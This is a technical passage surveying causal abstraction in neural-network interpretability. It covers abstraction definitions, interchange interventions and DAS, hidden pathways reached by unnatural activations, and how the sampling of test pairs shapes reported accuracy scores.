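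The definition also restricts ω. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, or nobody could carry it out. And if one low-level intervention extends another without undoing any of it, their translations must be related in the same way. Suppose the coarse variable is the sum of two quantities, and the first is 1 by default. Setting the second to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. In the detailed model, the second intervention extends the first, but in the coarse model it replaces "sum = 1" with "sum = 0", so the translation breaks the second requirement.

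Some coarse variables meet the definition. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the average of a group of causes and the average of their effects form an exact transformation under three conditions: the relations are linear, every cause has the same total influence on the effects, and interventions set whole groups at once. The result would no longer hold if the interventions also included, for example, setting one member of a group alone.

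Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformation is far too permissive, and they add requirements one at a time.

| Definition | Added requirement | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | the equation holds for every distribution of the background factors | unrelated models that agree in the only case with any probability |
| τ-abstraction | τ determines ω, and every high-level state translates some low-level state | a "high-level" model with more detail than the low-level one |
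| Strong τ-abstraction | every intervention on the high-level model has a low-level counterpart | high-level variables that nobody can set independently |
| Constructive abstraction | each high-level variable has its own part of the low-level model | high-level variables that share low-level parts |

The first requirement addresses an extreme case. Suppose two models allow no intervention except doing nothing, and each gives all the probability to a single background setting. If τ maps every state of one model to the one state that occurs in the other, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even if they have nothing in common. Beckers and Halpern conclude more generally that the high-level model is almost unconstrained when few interventions are allowed or few cases have positive probability.

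The second requirement stops researchers from choosing ω freely. Suppose X₁ determines X₂ in one model, while the two are independent in another. The allowed intervention in the first model sets X₁, and the one in the second sets both variables to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, each model counts as a transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link. Letting τ determine ω rules out this pairing.

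An image of 100 by 100 pixels illustrates the third requirement. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts them in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the image, so if the upper half is completely black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. The two counts therefore can't be set independently, so although they form a τ-abstraction of the image, it is not a strong one.

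Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, and Geiger and colleagues adopted it for neural networks in 2021, which is why an alignment gives each variable a separate part of the network. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, apart from minor technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. John Wentworth had earlier proposed a counterexample in comments on his review, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. In his example, the low-level model shuffles its variables and stores the order of the shuffle in another variable. Recovering any of the shuffled high-level variables requires that order, so they cannot each have a separate part of the low-level model. If such cases are genuine, a network could respond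 correctly to every intervention on a high-level model without keeping that model's variables in separate places, and a search for separate places would miss them.

### Coarse variables that are almost right

Few coarse models of real systems are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the example of El Niño, where a simple model replaces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature and predicts the outcomes only roughly. They measure how rough a model is by comparing the two routes in the commuting condition. With N for the detailed model and H for the coarse one, the distance between them is

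$$d(N, H) = \max_{i,\,u}\; d_H\Big(\tau\big(N_i(u)\big),\; H_{\omega(i)}(u')\Big)$$

Here u is a setting of the background factors (for a network, the input), u′ is its counterpart in H, and d_H measures how far apart two high-level states are. H is an α-approximate abstraction of N if the distance is at most α, and an exact τ-abstraction if it is 0. The researcher decides which errors matter by choosing d_H.

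Taking the maximum error can be too strict. Someone could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this, and a theory of room temperature need not cover it. Beckers and colleagues therefore let each low-level method of carrying out a high-level intervention have a probability. They average the error over these methods and the background settings, and report the high-level intervention with the largest average error.

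If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, the worst-case distance for Language in the eight-city network is 1, because some swaps fail completely. The average error for setting Language to German is 0.25, because the experimenter uses Vienna as the source half the time and half the bases ask for a capital. The share of all 256 pairs that fail is only 0.06. If the German-language sources were nine cities in Germany and one in Austria, the average error for German would drop to 0.05, although Language would be no better at distinguishing the two countries.

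Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give a definite meaning to coarse variables that violate the condition. In their example, the probability that a claim is approved is 0.9 under one cheap insurance plan, 0.1 under another cheap plan, and 0.9 under an expensive plan. An analyst who records only "cheap" or "expensive" cannot tell how a cheap plan affects approval, since the probability could be 0.9 or 0.1. Xia and Bareinboim treat the unrecorded detail, which cheap plan was sold, as random. The better plan makes up 80% of cheap plans sold by one company and 20% of those sold by another. The probability of approval with a cheap plan is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

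The example shows a drawback of this repair. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company affects approval even when the plan is fixed as "cheap", because it carries information about which cheap plan the customer has. The definition also does not specify how to distribute the lost detail, so the analyst has to choose.

In the cities example, the method would replace the prediction "Berlin" with "Berlin or Vienna, with equal probability". The new prediction could match the frequencies perfectly without predicting the result of any single swap. Such a match would support a claim about how often each capital follows when the source is a German-speaking city, but not the claim that N works out capitals from the language.

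### Variables that pass whatever the network does

The coarsest variable that still determines the answer has one value for each possible answer, so it is identical to the output. Any network that solves the task matches this variable somewhere, if only at the output, so saying that the network represents the answer adds nothing to saying that it gives the answer. This is why the total of three numbers had a perfect score at every layer of Pîslar and colleagues' addition network.

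At the opposite extreme, a variable merges nothing and has a different value for every input, and the matching swap replaces the whole hidden state. Whether that swap can fail depends on the type of network. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a single vector, its hidden state, which it updates at each step. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, write this as

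$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1})$$

where h is the hidden state, x the symbol just read and x̂ the predicted next symbol. Earlier symbols can affect later predictions only through h. If we replace all of h with its value from a source sequence, the network continues exactly as it would have continued the source. A high-level model that also takes its whole state from the source predicts the same continuation, so the test passes by construction for any algorithm that solves the task.

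In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later positions can use information from earlier ones, so swapping the whole state at one position can fail. Because this swap can fail, Grant and colleagues used it as a test. They found that small transformers trained to count recompute the number from the input symbols at every step instead of storing a running count in the latest state.

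When all later computation depends only on the swapped state, the network should give the source's answer under both the coarsest and the finest choice of variable, so the swap can't distinguish them. A swap is more informative if the predicted answer combines something from the source with something from the base, such as the source's country and the base's question. In DAS, the experimenter controls how much of the base state remains by choosing k, the number of coordinates to swap. A high IIA is less informative the closer k is to the full width of the state.

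### One count or two in a counting network

Grant and colleagues tested variables of different granularity in networks that had learned to reproduce a quantity. Each sequence contains 1 to 20 demonstration symbols followed by a trigger symbol, after which the network has to produce the same number of response symbols and stop. No symbol stands for a number. The multi-object version of the task has three kinds of demonstration symbol and a separate response symbol, while the same-object version uses one symbol for both purposes. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, leaving out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, and analyzed those that were more than 99% accurate.

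Two programs solve the task. The coarser one keeps a single Count, which goes up with each demonstration symbol and down with each response, and stops when Count reaches zero. The finer one keeps a Demo Count and a Resp Count, and stops when they are equal. Both also record which phase the sequence is in. During the response phase, Count equals Demo Count minus Resp Count, so it has the same value for "8 shown, 5 produced" as for "5 shown, 2 produced". This task doesn't require telling them apart, because three responses remain in both cases.

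The programs predict different results for swaps. Suppose the base has 8 demonstrations and 5 responses so far, and the source has 10 and 4. Swapping Count should make the network produce 6 more responses, since 6 remain in the source. Swapping only Demo Count should produce 10 − 5 = 5 more, and swapping only Resp Count should produce 8 − 4 = 4 more. Grant and colleagues trained DAS on 10,000 swaps and tested it on others. They counted a swap as correct only if the network produced every remaining response and then stopped.

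In the multi-object recurrent networks, the single variable Count had a higher IIA than Demo Count and Resp Count. The evidence is therefore stronger that these networks represent how many responses remain than that they separately represent how many symbols they have seen and how many they have produced. However, a program that kept two separate counts would solve the task just as well.

Neither program fit the same-object networks well when DAS used a rotation. Even a program designed after the researchers looked at one network's activity reached only 58.1%. They then allowed any invertible linear map, which, unlike a rotation, doesn't have to keep the variables at right angles. In GRUs, a type of recurrent network, IIA rose above 95% for both the coarse and the fine program. Grant and colleagues suggest that this happened because a linear map can build Count by subtracting one of the finer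 counts from the other. They don't conclude that the same-object networks have a distinct Count like the one they found in the multi-object networks. The linear maps didn't make every program fit, since IIA for another program reached 72.2% in multi-object GRUs and 89.4% in same-object ones.

The program treats the values of Count as separate whole numbers, with 7 as distinct from 8 as it is from 15. Grant and colleagues found that in a multi-object GRU with 128 units, IIA fell fairly smoothly as the counts grew larger and as the source's count got further from the base's. They call such a variable graded, meaning that it behaves partly like a position on a continuous scale. In a small LSTM, another type of recurrent network, a linear map placed Count on a single coordinate and still reached 82.6%. It is fair to say that the network represents the count for small numbers, but for large ones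 this implies more precision than the swaps show.

Uneven training could also explain the decline. A network that counts to 15 passes through all the smaller numbers, so it gets more practice with them, and the swaps used to train DAS contained more small counts for the same reason. Grant and colleagues acknowledge both biases but did not investigate them further. These biases could also explain the effect of distance, since two counts can differ by 15 only if one of them is at least 15. Training DAS equally often on every pair of counts would remove the bias in the swaps, but the network would still have had more practice with small numbers.

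## The range of inputs over which the claim is tested

After choosing a variable and its granularity, the experimenter has to choose the inputs for the swaps. If the inputs cover only a narrow range, two variables may change together on every tested input, as Country and Language did in the original six cities. The swaps can then support a claim about either variable, even if the network uses only one of them.

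Suppose every prompt to a network names both a city and its country, as in "Lyon, France". A network that uses only the country's name gives the same answers as one that infers the country from the city. An experimenter using only these prompts might report that the network knows where Lyon is. A mismatched prompt, such as "Lyon, Spain", would show which word the network uses.

### Two inputs that always match

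*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces this problem to five variables. The low-level model M has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. X₃ copies X₁, X₄ copies X₂, and the output X₅ copies X₃. The output therefore depends on X₁ alone. The post permits only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The high-level model M* is a chain in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and the output Y₃ copies Y₂. It would describe M correctly if Y₁ corresponded to X₁, but the post matches Y₁ with X₂:

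$$\tau(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5) = (x_2,\, x_3,\, x_5)$$

Under this alignment, M* represents X₂ as the cause of the output. The post tests the alignment by intervening on Y₂, which corresponds to setting X₃ in M. For example, when the input is (0, 0) and Y₂ is set to 1, X₃ becomes 1 in M and X₅ copies it. The five values are then 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, which τ translates to (0, 1, 1). In M*, Y₁ is 0, Y₂ is 1 and Y₃ copies Y₂, which also gives (0, 1, 1).

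| Input to M | Intervention | Values in M | Translation by τ | Prediction of M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | Y₂ set to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Y₂ set to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | none | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

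The first four rows cover every case the post permits, since setting Y₂ to the value it already has changes nothing. M* passes all of them. The last row adds the input (1, 0), for which M* predicts 0 but M produces 1.

Interchange interventions lead to the same conclusion. With two inputs there are four base-source pairs, and swapping X₃ gives the predicted output for all of them, so IIA is 1. Adding (1, 0) makes nine pairs, and the prediction fails for the three that use (1, 0) as the source, so IIA drops to 0.67. With all four possible inputs, it drops to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

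### Which of the replies succeed

The post concludes that causal abstraction, including a definition in Geiger and colleagues' 2025 theory, does not correctly capture the computation in M. One commenter replied that adding a suitable input could break any abstraction. For example, if each of the n tested inputs is given a number from 1 to n, another network could ignore the number unless it is above n, and then add 1 to its results. The high-level model would fit this network on all the original inputs but fail on a new input numbered above n. The post's author agreed, offered a similar construction, and found this unsurprising, since some assumption always has to rule out such networks.

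The construction is valid, and it shows that no finite set of tests can guarantee how an unknown network behaves on further inputs. But it doesn't answer the puzzle, because it replaces the network with a different one, while M stays the same in the puzzle. Matching Y₁ with X₁ gives correct predictions for all four possible inputs, and matching it with X₂ does so for only two.

Another commenter suggested that an explanation should include the condition under which it holds, here x₁ = x₂. Networks can learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on specially constructed ones. An explanation of their typical behavior is still useful if its limits are stated. The author agreed that M* predicts correctly under this condition, but denied that M* is then a good explanation of M, even on the two original inputs.

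Both are right, but about different claims. It is true that the output equals X₂ when the inputs are equal, and anyone can use this to predict the output. But X₂ doesn't cause the output on any input, because nothing leads from X₂ to X₅, and restricting the inputs can't change that. We know this only because we can see how M works. On the permitted inputs, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the tests support the claim that the output follows their shared value, but not the analyst's further claim that X₂ in particular is responsible.

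The author also believes that the puzzle points to a fundamental limitation of causal abstraction and has no easy fix, but acknowledges not having argued for this. The example supports a narrower claim about the tests, which intervene on X₃ but never on X₂ alone. Setting X₂ to 1 while X₁ stays at 0 would leave the output at 0 and refute the alignment, but this is equivalent to using the input (0, 1), which is outside the permitted range.

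### Swaps limited to values that real inputs produce

The input range also limits the values that the experimenter can swap in. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) define interchange abstraction, a weaker condition than constructive abstraction, because an experimenter may be able to check only values that the network itself produces. Interchange abstraction covers swaps of several variables at once, each with its own source input. Lorenz and Tull show that it is constructive abstraction restricted to values obtained in this way.

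Interchange abstraction can hold where constructive abstraction fails. Suppose a unit can take the values 0, 1 and 2, but real inputs produce only 0 and 1. Suppose also that τ translates 0 as false and both 1 and 2 as true, while the network outputs "true" when the unit is 1 and "false" when it is 0 or 2. Swapping in values from real inputs always gives the predicted answer, so interchange abstraction holds. Constructive abstraction fails because setting the unit to 2 should give "true" but gives "false". Ignoring the value 2 seems reasonable for a claim about how the network works in ordinary use, but it would be a serious omission for a claim about what would happen if someone amplified the unit.

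Removing inputs from the range can also remove values from the test, which makes interchange abstraction easier to satisfy. In the puzzle, X₃ takes both its values on the two permitted inputs, and the definition includes no swaps of input variables, so the false alignment passes this test too.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires every high-level mechanism to correspond to an arrangement of low-level mechanisms. This would rule out matching Y₁ with X₂ alone, because M has no mechanism leading from X₂ to X₃. The requirement would probably exclude much less in a trained network, where a unit typically receives input from most of the previous layer. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

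### Abstractions that hold for other distributions

The puzzle uses only two inputs, whereas Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation has to hold for every distribution of the inputs. These include distributions that give all the probability to one input, so the high-level model has to be right about each input separately, however rare. The puzzle's alignment satisfies the commuting equation when (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/2. It fails for every distribution that gives (1, 0) any probability, so it isn't a uniform transformation.

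Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, consider uniform abstractions infeasible to learn because learning them would require data from infinitely many distributions, some of them unattainable. They propose requiring the equation to hold only for a limited set of relevant distributions. In their method, DiRoCA, this set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the observed one. The distance between two distributions depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. With a radius of 0, the equation has to hold only for the observed distribution. As the radius grows, the requirement approaches uniform abstraction.

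The puzzle shows how the radius works, although Felekis and colleagues would exclude its perfectly matched inputs because they assume independent background factors. Suppose 1% of the probability moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a distance of 1. Felekis and colleagues use the square root of the average squared distance, which is √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. A radius of 0.1 therefore includes a distribution in which the two inputs differ 1% of the time, and M* is wrong in exactly those cases. Testing over any radius above 0 shows that the alignment is false, but if the radius is small, the measured error is also small.

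DiRoCA learns the translation τ, in the form of a matrix, from samples of both models:

1. Estimate the background noise behind the samples of each model.
2. Shift the noise, within the permitted radius, in the way that most increases the disagreement between the two sides of the commuting equation.
3. Adjust the matrix to reduce that disagreement, and repeat from step 2.

Felekis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the disagreement any permitted shift can cause. They also calculate how large the radius must be to include the true distribution with high probability. For models with more than two variables, this radius shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d the number of variables in the larger model. If d is 6, halving the radius takes about 64 times as many samples, so the guarantee would be of little use for a site with thousands of activations.

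Felekis and colleagues tested DiRoCA on simulated systems, data from battery manufacturing, and images of colored digits. When they added noise to all the test data, the average error on the digits was 215 for DiRoCA, 471 for the best existing method they tested, and about 22,200 for the same approach without protection against shifts. On the battery data, DiRoCA's error was 297 and the unprotected version's was 320, a small gap given that results varied by about 150. These figures use the radius from the theory. The radius that performed best lowered DiRoCA's error to 48 on the digits and 268 on the battery data, but an experimenter would not know that radius in advance.

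In the linear simulations, DiRoCA did slightly worse than the unprotected version on clean data, because it is optimized for shifts that were absent from that data. In a nonlinear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, DiRoCA did better even on clean data.

The method assumes that the causal graphs of the two models and the match between their interventions are already known, but an interpretability researcher usually has to discover both. It also needs a measure of how far apart two inputs are. The analyst would therefore have to make one more choice, such as whether "Lyon, Spain" is a small or a large departure from "Lyon, France".

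### Combinations that the network never produces

To separate two variables, an experimenter has to create cases in which one changes without the other. If the network never produces such cases by itself, the experiment may show how it reacts to an unfamiliar state instead of how it normally works. The risk increases with the range of inputs, because base and source inputs that differ in more respects can be combined in more unnatural ways.

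Limiting swaps to recorded values does not prevent this, because a swap can combine recorded values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the natural activations at a site fill a disk of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the disk's edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and outside the disk. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates eventually leaves the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured departures from natural activations in three common methods, including a version of DAS.

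Leaving the natural region can be harmless. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 may create a combination that no input produces, but the output stays the same. The departure matters when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They illustrate this with a network that receives four activations and has three units:

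$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activation vectors. To change a B into an A, the experimenter adds the difference between the average A vector and the average B vector, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

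| Vector | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second A with h₁ from the first A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The intervention on the first B makes the network output A, but the whole effect comes from u₃, which is 0 for every natural vector. If we move the altered vector to the nearest point between the two natural A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the total is 0 and the effect disappears. The intervention therefore changes the output to A without showing how the network recognizes an A. In the last row, an ordinary swap between two natural vectors also activates u₃, although the output was already A.

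A departure from natural activations can also have no effect on the tested inputs but change the answer on others. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a context value and a third class, C. After the same intervention on the first B, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With natural activations, the network never answers C when the context value is below 1. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would see the intervention succeed every time.

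### Right answers by the wrong route

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful swaps use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models chose between "he" and "she" after prompts like "The king from Paris said that". In the other, they chose a verb that agreed with its subject. The planted units were inactive on every prompt in the experiment, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. Liu and Chen switched the units off after each intervention to see whether a success depended on them.

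DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when a DAS direction trained on the altered model succeeded, the planted units supplied most of the decision 81–100% of the time for three of the four kinds of pathway. On verb agreement, the figure was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. When Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the directions that carried most of the genuine signal, it still succeeded on 8–26% of the pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways. These results show that a high IIA can come from a hidden pathway when an easy one exists. They don't measure how often such pathways occur in ordinary networks, because Liu and Chen designed theirs to have a strong effect.

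In the pronoun task, a safeguard that rejected swaps producing activations far from the natural ones would have tended to remove the genuine successes and keep those that used the wrong mechanism. By two common distance measures, the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while the genuine mechanism often needs a larger one.

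Their own test repeats the intervention while keeping each neuron in later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Scores show how well a test distinguishes successes that use the wrong mechanism from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations of neurons did better in most cases, but no version was reliable in all of them.

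Liu and Chen then applied the main test to unaltered models. Ordinary interventions, including standard DAS, relied on out-of-range neurons in at most 0.8% of successes. But when DAS was barred from the main directions in Qwen, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement relied on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen call these 49 successes candidates because nobody can confirm them by switching off an unknown pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't. The results for standard DAS are therefore some evidence that it rarely relies on pathways that push neurons out of range, but they give almost no information about whether it relies on pathways that don't.

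Both groups tried to train DAS to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each altered vector close to the average natural vector with the same values of the high-level variables. In a replication of the price-comparison experiment, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA. Liu and Chen's findings on distance suggest that this may not be enough, since a vector can look natural at the site and still activate a hidden pathway further on. They instead penalized unnatural activity in later layers, and tested this only in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, with the three kinds of pathway that DAS had exploited most, their penalty cut the share of successes that mainly used planted units from nearly 100% to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS could not use the genuine directions,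 at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

Whether a unit's activity counts as natural also depends on the input range. Liu and Chen set each planted unit's threshold just above the highest value its input reached on their prompts. Another prompt might push the input above that threshold in an ordinary run, and the unit's activity would then be part of the network's normal behavior. They estimated every neuron's normal range from the same prompts, and acknowledge that using separate natural text would give a stricter standard.

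The safest way to test two variables that always occur together is to use a real input that separates them, if one exists. Running the network on "Lyon, Spain" produces all the activations in a single run, so the experimenter doesn't have to combine parts of two. The prompt may still be unusual for a network that has rarely seen a city paired with the wrong country, and the network's answer could reflect how it handles contradictions more than how it finds the country of Lyon.

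## How test pairs are sampled and what an average score hides

Two experimenters can agree on the high-level model, the alignment and the input range and still report different scores, because each also decides how often every base-source pair comes up. IIA is an average over that pair distribution. If we sort the pairs into groups, for instance by the question the base asks, we can write the average as

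$$\mathrm{IIA} = \sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{IIA}_g$$

where IIA_g is the score within group g and w_g is the group's share of the tested pairs. The scores within the groups depend on the network and the hypothesis. The experimenter sets the shares.

### A false hypothesis that scores 90%

The city network N covers eight cities, including Vienna and Berlin, and the site carries the city's country. An experimenter proposes that the site carries only the language, and that N finds capitals directly from the city's name. This hypothesis is right about every language question, but wrong about a capital question whenever the two cities in the test pair are in different countries.

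Let p be the share of tests in which the base asks for a capital, and let every test pair two cities from different countries. The score is then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot 0 = 1-p$$

If half of the tests ask for a capital, the hypothesis scores 0.5 and the experimenter drops it. If only 10% do, it scores 0.9, and at 5% it reaches 0.95, the score the example required for saying that the network knows something. The network, the alignment and the set of possible inputs are the same in all three cases.

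The choice of cities also affects the score. If a share d of the pairs cross a border, IIA is 1 − pd. Of the 64 ordered pairs of the eight cities, 52 cross a border, so drawing all 64 equally often at p = 0.1 gives an IIA of about 0.92. If both cities always come from the same country, the score is perfect at any p.

The correct hypothesis, that the site carries the country, scores 1 under all these distributions. A score that changes when only the sampling changes is therefore a sign that the hypothesis fails on some kinds of pair. Scoring each kind separately can show which.

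### Pairs that separate two hypotheses

A pair is discriminating if the hypotheses being compared predict different outputs after the swap. For Country and Language, these are the pairs in which the base asks for a capital and the cities lie in different countries. On every other pair the two predictions are identical, so both hypotheses pass or both fail. If a share q of the pairs is discriminating, the two scores can't differ by more than q. With q = 0.1, even a completely wrong hypothesis scores at most 0.1 below the right one, and an experimenter could easily attribute that gap to a slightly inaccurate rotation.

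In 2021, Geiger and colleagues concentrated on what they called impactful pairs, where the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output. A site that has no effect on the output can't score well on these pairs, but a rival variable still can. The Language hypothesis predicts a change only for language questions, and it gets all of those right. Its failures are all among the pairs where it predicts no change, so on its impactful pairs alone it scores 1 whatever p is. A good test therefore also needs pairs in which the output should stay the same.

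### How the MIB benchmark builds its pairs

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, presented a benchmark that tests all interpretability methods on the same base-source pairs. They argue that the source largely defines the task. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". If the source replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one rather than producing the right name. They also warn that naive sampling can miss crucial cases, so they design the sources separately for each task.

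The multiple-choice test pairs are meant to distinguish the position of the correct option from its answer letter. Each source input differs from the base input in the position, the letters or both. In the example below, the base input has options A to D, and the fourth is correct.

| What the source changes | Source's labels and correct option | Prediction if the site carries the position | Prediction if it carries the letter | Output if the site has no effect |
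|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A, B, C, D; second | B | B | D |
| Letters | K, L, M, N; fourth | D | N | D |
| Both | K, L, M, N; second | B | L | D |

If the source changes only the position, the first two possibilities predict the same output. If it changes only the letters, their predictions differ, but a site that carries the position looks the same as one that does nothing. All three predictions differ only when the source changes both the position and the letters.

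For two-digit addition, the variable is the carried digit. Half of the sources are random and change the carry about half the time, so a site with no effect would pass about half of these tests. In the other half, the source keeps the tens digits and changes the carry, as when the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. The swap should then turn 92 into 82. A site with no effect fails all of these tests, so it would score about 25% overall, compared with about 50% on random pairs alone.

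In this test, DAS averaged 31% across the layers of Gemma-2 2B and 54% across those of Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma result chance-level and see only weak signs of success in Llama. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that linear methods miss.

The benchmark also includes questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the base questions are about the attribute that the swap is meant to change, and the rest are about another attribute. This balance corresponds to p = 0.5 in the city example. Replacing the whole vector transfers every attribute, so it should succeed on the first half and often fail on the second. Its scores, averaged over layers, ranged from 45% to 53%, while those for DAS ranged from 57% to 75%.

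The balance applies only to the pairs that remain after filtering. Mueller and colleagues discard every example in which the network answers the base or the source wrongly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the hypothesis. Gemma answered 65% of the additions correctly. If its errors on bases and sources were unrelated, only about 42% of the random pairs would remain, and the score would describe only how Gemma adds when it answers correctly.

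Curated pairs may matter more for testing an alignment than for finding it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* varied the input pairing and the training target separately, and found that the curated pairing was "worth little on its own". Random pairs can be enough to train a good direction and still include too few cases that would distinguish it from a bad one.

A score that only counts successes loses information even when the pairs are well chosen. A swap counts as correct whether the predicted answer wins narrowly or by a wide margin. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared directions learned by DAS with swaps of the whole state, which show what the network itself does with the source. In 1,103 cases, the DAS direction had a larger effect than the whole-state swap could account for. Its accuracy was significantly higher than the whole-state swap's in 555 of these cases and significantly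 lower in 13. In the other 535, the accuracies did not differ significantly, so comparing them did not reveal the excess effect. Two directions can therefore have the same accuracy even if the network itself accounts for much more of one direction's effect than the other's.

### An explanation that worked for short lists

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to link each person to a food. Swap tests had suggested that models do this by position. The model identifies that the question is about the second group (Ann and pie), then retrieves the name from that group. The clearest evidence came from lists of two or three groups, often with questions only about the last item in a group. This explanation fit less well in studies with seven groups.

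In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and considered two other mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the network stores the word the question mentions and looks up its partner. In the reflexive mechanism, it stores a pointer to the answer word. They designed pairs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one pair, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves.

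| What the swap transfers | Value in the source | Predicted answer for the base |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the group | second | jam |
| Word in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| Nothing relevant | none | tea |

The researchers swapped the state at the last word of the prompt, in the last layer before the network retrieves the answer. With 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when the question in the source was about the first or last group. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. The rest followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism, or came from a group near the predicted position. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

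A list of two or three groups has at most one middle group, so the earlier tests contained few or none of the cases in which position fails. Sampling is only part of the explanation, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that the positional mechanism became less effective in the middle as the list grew. The earlier results could therefore have been correct for short lists.

The pairs also could not show whether the site carried a pointer to the answer or the answer itself, since either could make the network answer "pie" after the swap. To separate these, the researchers changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the base. A finished answer would make the network output "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing in the base to point to. The network did not output "cod" at the layer they had chosen, but it did one layer later, so the earlier result was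 not due to a general bias against answers from outside the list.

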